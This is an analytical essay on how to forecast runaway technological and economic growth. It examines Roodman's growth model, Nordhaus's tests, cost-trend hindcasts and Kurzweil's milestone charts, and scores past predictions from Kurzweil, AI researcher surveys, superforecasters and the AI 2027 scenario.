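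The most thorough recent attempt, David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), uses the total output of the world economy instead of population. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In his model, the growth rate can rise as the economy gets larger, and random shocks such as plagues and wars push output up or down, with effects that carry forward. Roodman fitted this model to the historical record. On the resulting trend line, the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles.

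Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, and half of the runs reached infinite output by 1527. In a smaller set of twenty runs, one reached it by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. When he started from the actual output of 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance of avoiding it in the model was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

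He also tested the model against historical data. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many paths to that date and recorded the percentile at which the real figure fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly, with about one in ten above the 90th.

When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the start of the Industrial Revolution. Three given dates in a row would all land that high by luck only once in a thousand times. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, were all low in the simulated range. So the model underestimated the largest acceleration on record and has overestimated growth since. Its trend line puts current world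 economic growth at about 9% a year, roughly three times the actual rate.

The misses matter for the date because they suggest that the equation has the wrong form. The range of 2031 to 2063 accounts for the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not for an error in the equation's form.

Roodman defends the curve by arguing that standard economics supports it. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output rises to 4, because doubling the first three doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. If investment then rises in line with output, each input grows from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming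 that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people spend on it, which is hard to believe.

But the theory doesn't determine what happens next. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy went through the same long acceleration and then collapsed. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), argues that the impossible prediction of infinity is a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and could spike or plunge, not a reason to throw out the whole approach. It seems that one can infer at most this instability from such a fit, not when a spike or plunge would happen.

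The result also depends heavily on where the data begin. World output over the past 12,000 years suggests an explosion in growth by mid-century, but the steady growth of American incomes over the past 150 years, taken alone, suggests none.

### Signs that should come first

The economist William Nordhaus asked what else would have to be true if machines were about to cause explosive growth, and looked for evidence of it in American statistics.

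Nordhaus supposes that machines can easily replace people and that computers and software keep getting cheaper. Firms then use more and more of them, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software) receive a growing share of all income, while workers' share heads towards zero. Growth speeds up because machines, unlike workers, are produced by the economy. In a simulation where computers improve by 10% a year, growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes too high to fit on the chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, the level above which Nordhaus counted growth as a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%.

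Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, for 12 indicators in all. These are the verdicts as of 1 July 2026:

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers easily | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
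| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Dropped, since it could go either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share had been rising by just under half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100. The projected date for computers and software was even later.

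Those dates are the weakest part of his argument because he got them by extending a straight line, and people who predict an acceleration expect that line to bend. In Nordhaus's own simulation, growth stays ordinary for most of the period before the explosion. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, asks whether his tests are a good check on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. They are a good check on whether an explosion had begun by the time of his data, but a much weaker check on whether one will come from machines nobody had built yet.

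A test can also get the direction of the predicted change wrong, as the capital–output test shows. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford team thinks this might happen early on, but that each machine would eventually produce so much more that the ratio of capital to output would fall. If the forecast is consistent with both a rise and a fall, the test can't count against it.

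The Stanford team reaches its verdicts by fitting a trend to each indicator's data from about 1997 to 2019, then simulating how the indicator would have moved if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A current value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. Six of the 12 indicators score mild or better, including two that score strong, but two or three would be expected to score mild or better by chance if nothing had changed since 2010.

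The baseline is flat, so an indicator that was already climbing before 2010 and kept climbing will be rated "strong" even if it never sped up. Both strong indicators fit that description. The indicators also overlap, so the six positive results aren't six separate pieces of evidence. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth are neutral, and the team sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

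One of the new indicators is directly relevant to self-copying factories. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately pays for machines rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If the machines' share reached 100%, the factories could copy themselves without people. That share is currently flat or falling slightly.

The ratings can also change quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and has since raised the rating to mild. If people expected a much richer future, they would see less need to save, and rates would be high. But heavy government borrowing also raises rates.

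Productivity figures are just as open to argument, because a single good year can't separate the possible explanations for it. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, estimates American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of the past decade. He thinks the country is starting to "harvest" earlier investment in AI, though he wants several more periods of data before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that puts the underlying gain near zero once the effect of the investment boom is removed. It adds that tighter immigration policy raised average productivity by taking many workers out of less productive industries such as farming and construction.

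Signs of acceleration should appear inside AI companies before they appear in national statistics. For example, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which the national accounts would not have shown.

### Pretending it is an earlier year

A hindcast is a fairer test of a forecasting rule than a good fit, because the forecaster has to commit to an answer before seeing the data that will score it. Here is a small one with invented numbers. A device costs this much in its first years on the market:

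| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $88 | $82 | $70 | $66 | $59 |

The forecaster pretends that it is year 5 and tries two rules. One assumes the cost keeps falling by the same percentage, which has averaged 10% a year. The other assumes it keeps falling by the same dollar amount, which has averaged $8.20 a year.

| | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
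| Same percentage each year | $53 | $35 | $21 |
| Same amount each year | $51 | $18 | −$23 |
| Actual cost | $54 | $41 | $27 |

Both rules look accurate after one year. By year 10 the second is badly wrong, and by year 15 it predicts a cost below zero. The first rule does better, but its error also grows. The actual cost is 2% higher than forecast after one year, 18% after five and 31% after ten. The forecaster would then repeat the test from every other possible starting year, and for many other products, to see which rule does best on average.

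Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did so for 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They compared six rules:

- **Moore's law**, in its general form: cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- **Wright's law:** cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.
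- **Wright's law with a delay** of one year.
- **Goddard's law:** cost depends on how many units are made each year, so progress comes from larger factories.
- **Nordhaus's rule**, which combines Moore and Wright.
- **The rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen**, which combines Wright and Goddard.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so wild that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. It had enough adjustable parameters to fit the noise in the data as well as the trend. Any elaborate model of economic history supported mainly by a close fit may have the same problem.

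Errors grew with time at a similar rate under all the rules. Nagy and colleagues measured the error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root rises by about 0.025 a year. For example, they used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

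Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If the total number of units ever made doubles every three years, then a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by that percentage every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later hindcast, again found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

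Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production accelerates, which is the case that matters here. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every three years. Both laws then predict that after nine years the cost will be 51% of its starting value. If robots speed up production so that the total doubles every year, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall to 13%, while Moore's law still predicts 51%. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which production broke from its trend to tell which forecast would be right.

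Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a simple rule ought to be. They treat each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last five yearly changes, then:

typical error after t years = K × √(2 × (t + t² ÷ 5))

K measures how much the yearly changes vary. The t in the bracket comes from new shocks, and the t² ÷ 5 comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error the further ahead one looks. In the invented example K is 0.041, so the formula gives typical errors of about 7%, 20% and 37% after one, five and ten years. The actual errors were smaller than these, at 2%, 18% and 31%.

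Farmer and Lafond tested the idea with 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Estimating the trend from more years of data made the forecasts better. The fastest-improving technologies were also the most erratic. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, real progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, which is mild evidence against a general tendency to accelerate.

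"How predictable is technological progress?" starts with 66 technologies and keeps the 53 with a clear record of falling costs. The 13 it leaves out include nuclear power, which got more expensive. Its results therefore cover only technologies already known to be improving, and brain emulation and molecular assemblers don't have that kind of record.

Trends can also break, as the trend in the cost of sequencing a human genome did twice. A forecaster who extended the late-2007 trend forward to January 2012 would have put the cost nearly 160 times too high. One who then extended the new, faster trend for another five years would have put it hundreds of times too low. Farmer and Lafond, whose data include breaks like these, find that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But anyone who forecasts runaway progress is predicting that a trend will break. Hindcasts on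 ordinary technologies can show how unusual that would be, but not whether AI is the exception.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's most famous chart, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses events instead of measurements. For each milestone, from the origin of life to the personal computer, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from a billion years or more to about a decade. Extended a little further, the line seems to reach a point where milestones arrive all at once.

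A chart that plots the gap after each milestone against the milestone's age would show gaps shrinking toward the present almost regardless of what had happened. The next milestone on the list must already have happened, so the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time since it occurred. People also remember more of the recent past. If someone compiling the list picks about as many milestones from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those, the gaps shrink in proportion to the milestones' age, and the points form a straight line.

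One way to see the problem is to draw the chart in a different year:

| Drawn in 1826 | Years to next event | Drawn in 2026 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, 10,000 BC | 6,800 | Farming, 10,000 BC | 6,800 |
| Writing, 3200 BC | 4,649 | Writing, 3200 BC | 4,649 |
| Printing press, 1450 | 319 | Printing press, 1450 | 432 |
| Watt's patent, 1769 | 56 | Power stations, 1882 | 95 |
| Steam railway, 1825 | | Personal computer, 1977 | 45 |
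| | | ChatGPT, 2022 | |

Each chart shows a singularity at around the time the chart was made. The second list omits the steam engine and the railway because later inventions now overshadow them, and a list made in 2226 might omit ChatGPT for the same reason.

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his argument, so he combined 15 lists, including ones from an encyclopaedia and a museum. This keeps one person's preferences from determining the result, but nearly all of the lists were compiled by modern people, who share the same view of the past. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled lists that Kurzweil drew on, thought an S-shaped curve described the events better and that change was already close to its fastest rate.

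Kremer's population estimates do show that history has accelerated, and producing them didn't require deciding which inventions were important. But the milestone chart isn't evidence of how much it has accelerated, or of when the acceleration will end.

### One history, and few accelerations

More data would fix some of these problems, but not the main one, which is that there is only one world economy. Its growth has sped up dramatically perhaps three times, with hunting, farming and industry. A rule for when such jumps happen can easily be made to fit three cases, but there is no fourth to test it on. Kremer's separated continents are the nearest thing to repeated trials, and there were only a handful of them. Roodman's 10,000 alternative histories don't add to the evidence, because the model he was testing generated them.

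Exponential growth and growth toward a ceiling also tend to look alike until late. Suppose a technology follows the standard S-shaped curve, doubling every year at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. Its growth rate is 1% below its starting value when the technology reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below at 10%. Most economic data are too noisy to show a 10% drop in the growth rate, yet by then the technology has only about three doublings left.

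A forecaster can still say in advance what would count against a prediction. The best things to watch are growth rates, since the population formula failed on those first:

- **A finite-time singularity in world output.** Roodman's trend line, with its date of 2047, implies growth of about 10% a year by 2030 and 15% by 2035. Even the latest date in his range, 2063, implies more than 6% by 2035. If the world economy is still growing by 3% then, the curve has failed, and moving the date back a decade each time someone refits it would not rescue it.
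- **A software intelligence explosion.** As AI takes over more of the research, algorithmic efficiency should double in less and less time, and by more than extra staff and chips can explain. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for a year or two and the doubling time stayed the same or grew, that would be strong evidence that the loop is too weak.
- **An industrial explosion.** Machines' share of the cost of electronics should climb towards 100%, and factories should take less and less time to pay for their own replacement. If capable robots were cheap and plentiful and neither of these had moved, some other bottleneck would be holding production back.
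- **No runaway at all.** This forecast can fail early as well. A year of double-digit growth in a rich country that wasn't recovering from a slump would be hard to square with it, and so would several successive generations of AI that each arrived sooner than the last and improved on it by more, while staff and computing power stayed fixed.

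## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Once a forecaster has written down what would count against a prediction, other people can score it. Many of the technology forecasts scored so far were wrong, especially the longest-range ones. Recent AI forecasts mostly underestimated progress, while the people who worked on molecular factories and simulated brains expected them far too soon.

### What makes a forecast possible to score

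New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how evaluators in a large study by the analytics firm BryceTech decided which forecasts were usable. Each had to name a technology, an event and a time frame, and be clear enough to compare with later evidence. For example, evaluators could test a forecast that driverless ground vehicles would do a particular military supply job by a particular year, but not "Robotics will become more important," which almost anything that happens could confirm. They used 2,016 documents to check which events had happened.

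One prediction in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is so unclear that judges could reasonably disagree about whether it came true. He predicted that by 2019 a growing part of most jobs would consist of the employee's own learning. When Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked for volunteers to judge the book's predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a reader quoted this one and asked what Kurzweil was talking about. A judge who counts compulsory training videos and hours spent working out new software would probably mark it true. Another judge might look for formal training in employment statistics, find no growth and mark it false.

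Forecasts that come with a probability need a different kind of score, since an event that had a 7% chance can still happen. The usual one is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI did so in September 2026, so his score is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events given a 7% chance should still happen about once in fourteen tries, but with a few hundred forecasts one can check whether they do.

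A forecast's score also needs to be compared with that of a simple rule. For the length of software tasks that AI can complete, one such rule is that the length doubles every 131 days. Starting from the best model's 1.5 hours in April 2026, this gives almost six hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted 3.4 hours, which implied that the doubling time would lengthen to about seven months. METR's measurement in May made their forecast unlikely to be right.

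### Kurzweil's marks

| Judge | Year predicted | Statements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | About as many right as wrong |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | More than half strongly wrong |

In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions from several of his books. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

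Armstrong's volunteers used only the 1999 book. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he recruited them on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit to assess the predictions for 2009. Each received the statements in a different random order so that people who gave up early wouldn't all have marked the same ones. Of the 18 who offered to help, nine did. They found slightly more than a tenth of the statements impossible to decide. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He reasoned that even 30% correct would be much better than chance because these weren't yes-or-no questions.

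Kurzweil's 2019 predictions did considerably worse, as Armstrong reports in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). The two sets are useful to compare because he wrote both in the same book, and the second looked twice as far ahead. He was mostly predicting advances, so a wrong prediction usually meant that the advance hadn't come yet, which fits poorly with his theory that progress speeds up.

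IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that many of Kurzweil's predictions have enough loopholes that they can hardly be proved wrong. If so, even the volunteers' marks may be too high.

### Do other futurists do better?

Some forecasters are famous because they guessed right, which can bias a test of famous forecasters' accuracy. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tried to avoid this problem in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who made many predictions about technology but are famous for their novels. Arb used only their nonfiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up the result as not great but not terrible.

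Many of Arb's verdicts are open to debate, as with Kurzweil. Karnofsky also points out that today's forecasters put far more work into their predictions than the novelists did. They survey hundreds of researchers, state probabilities and practise on questions with known answers. That is a reason to hope their forecasts will be more accurate, but it doesn't show that they will be.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists assess the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Kahn and Wiener could see that electronics was getting steadily cheaper, and this continued for the rest of the century. They had no comparable trend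 to rely on in most other fields.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy, and only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but Fye and colleagues couldn't explain why from their data.

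They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so no general correction, such as adding a third to every predicted wait, would fix technology forecasts. Forecasts of runaway progress are usually opinions about something decades away, and both reliance on opinion and a long time span went with low accuracy. Forecasts of AI over the next year or two have the advantage of a shorter time span.

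Short-range forecasts can still fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and marks them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The same people make and mark the predictions, though they publish their reasons.

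### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people. The table gives the years by which this has a 50% chance of happening, according to their combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
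| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in a little over a year, after ChatGPT was released. The last two columns also seem inconsistent. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation, yet in 2023 the researchers put the second milestone 69 years later. The wording of the question changed the answers far more than seven years of progress did, so these dates aren't firm beliefs that one could sensibly correct by a few years.

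A later forecast was much more clearly wrong. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so 21 months after the survey. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

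### Experts against superforecasters

The best-designed test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' accuracy on them.

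Overall they were about equally accurate. On AI both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
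| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because the same language models improved on all of these tests for much the same reasons. Someone who misjudged those models in 2022 was bound to get most of the questions wrong.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Advances they expected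 in six months generally took six to eighteen.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one exception, a survey whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and it scored 81%. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and their forecast of the leading companies' revenue was only half the actual figure. Respondents were interested enough in AI to fill in a forecasting survey about it, which may be why they did better.

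Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for this apparent bias by predicting slower progress would have made forecasts for the next few years less accurate.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked 264 panellists how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is equivalent to electricity. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 to 7.89, and experts by 0.20 to 8.06. Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts in earlier forecasts, and they also raised their estimates more, so the newer forecasts may already have less of the old error.

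### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough dates and figures for people to check. In it, they complained that claims about the future are often too vague. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median dates were later, so events could run somewhat behind the scenario without contradicting their forecast.

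The forecasters graded their own scenario by converting each prediction into a pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed a year after publication would take 16 months. The scenario had leading AI companies valued at $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. On that measure, events moved at less than half the predicted pace.

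AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions were right, including that general-purpose agents would struggle to find users while coding agents took off. The leading American companies were within two months of each other, while the scenario had predicted a lead of three to nine months.

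The 65% figure depends on some choices of method. The graders averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. For the length of coding tasks, the pace was 104% or 66%, depending on which of two curves is used. There are two because the graph they originally published contained an error.

A later note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. By then the graders had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of the worst misses. They also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, a step the scenario described for mid-2026, and that surveys showed no rise in public attention to AI.

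The predictions are specific enough for other people to check. *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone with no connection to the authors, gives each prediction one of six ratings, with the evidence for and against. The tracker isn't completely independent, since it uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of its reference points.

In August, AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. But in November, METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic and of AI's share in it implied that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

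An event that had a 4% chance under one model can be bad luck, but it is strong evidence against that model if the chance was much higher under a rival. If a forecaster had 80% confidence in the first model and 20% in a rival that put the chance at 40%, their confidence in the rival should rise to about 71% once the event happened. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds, and now expect that AI in 2027 could replace all of a company's human researchers unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

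Mowshowitz also thinks METR's findings are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised, since staff at the companies had been saying much the same for months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates many others use, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

In September, Naam compared measured progress with the scenario and reached the opposite conclusion, that the real world looks nothing like it. He saw no sign of a runaway, but he was writing before METR published its assessment, which weakens that claim. He also argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. This is still a fair objection, because METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks.

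*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the figure of 1.7. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the speedup, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments, so Tadepalli expects the extra chips to explain about as much of the speedup as AI does. He also cites a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. From answers like these, he calculates that AI makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

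If Tadepalli is right, progress on this measure is still behind the scenario. The two sides disagree less about what has happened at Anthropic than about why it happened, and much of the evidence that could settle this is confidential.

### Too early for brains and assemblers

Forecasts for the other candidate technologies have tended to be too early rather than too late. In 1995, Wired magazine asked Eric Drexler and four other specialists when the first molecular assembler would exist. Drexler chose 2015 and the others gave dates from 2000 to 2025, but nobody has built one.

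In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. He led the campaign for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases and computing tools that many researchers use, but no simulated human brain. The best-known simulation from Markram's own group, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 rat neurons, and a human brain has about 2.8 million times as many.

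| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 | Too early |
| Drexler, 1995: molecular assembler | 2015 | Too early by at least 11 years |
| Markram, 2009: simulated human brain | 2019 | Too early by at least 7 years |
| AI researchers, 2024: major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Too late by about 28 years |

The first row shows that people have not always underestimated AI. For decades the typical forecast of human-level AI was too early, and forecasts of particular AI achievements became too late only recently. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known claims, beginning with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would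 more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

Who was forecasting probably explains part of the difference. Drexler, Good and Markram were describing ideas they believed in, and Markram needed money for his. The surveys and panels consist mostly of people with less at stake in any one date. AI company leaders also fit this pattern, because their forecasts were slightly too early in the same months when the panels' forecasts were too late.

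From about 2012, AI also had a steady trend for forecasters to extend, because developers had a method that improved whenever they spent more on it and investors kept giving them more to spend. Forecasters of molecular assemblers and brain emulation had no such trend, so they were guessing when someone would solve problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. This is a reason to give wide ranges of dates for both, but not to assume that they will always arrive later than forecast. A sustained period of cheap, automated brain mapping could give brain emulation a similar trend.

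### Does a good record count for an event with no precedent?

The 2022 tournament also asked about the rest of the century, and on those questions the experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups did about equally well on the questions whose answers are now known, so three years of results can't show which group's forecasts for 2100 are more accurate.

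We can still learn something from forecasts on ordinary questions, because a runaway would have to pass through ordinary stages. AI would have to get better at research tasks, companies would have to use it for research, progress would have to speed up, and the speedup would then have to sustain itself. Someone who was badly wrong about the first stage should lose some credibility on the rest. But the stages differ enough that a forecaster may not make the same error about each. Todd predicted much slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but he was right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Raising all his forecasts by the same amount would have made the accurate ones worse.

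The last stage, self-sustaining acceleration, also has the thinnest forecasting record. Nobody has been scored on predicting it, because no question about it has ever resolved. A forecaster who had said "no runaway this year" every year since 1965 would have been right every time, but those forecasts would be no use as a warning.

Questions about the middle stages would be more informative. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters answered one such question, on whether AI would triple the rate of progress. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. Public benchmarks can't measure this growth accurately, so METR proposed that a panel of experts judge how much the models had improved.

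This again raises the problem of who judges the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with it similarly in its AGI question, by asking panellists to predict what most of the panel will one day believe. Such questions are easy to misread, because a prediction of how many colleagues will choose a scenario isn't the same as the probability that the scenario will come true. The institute had to correct its *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had wrongly presented the answers to one such question.
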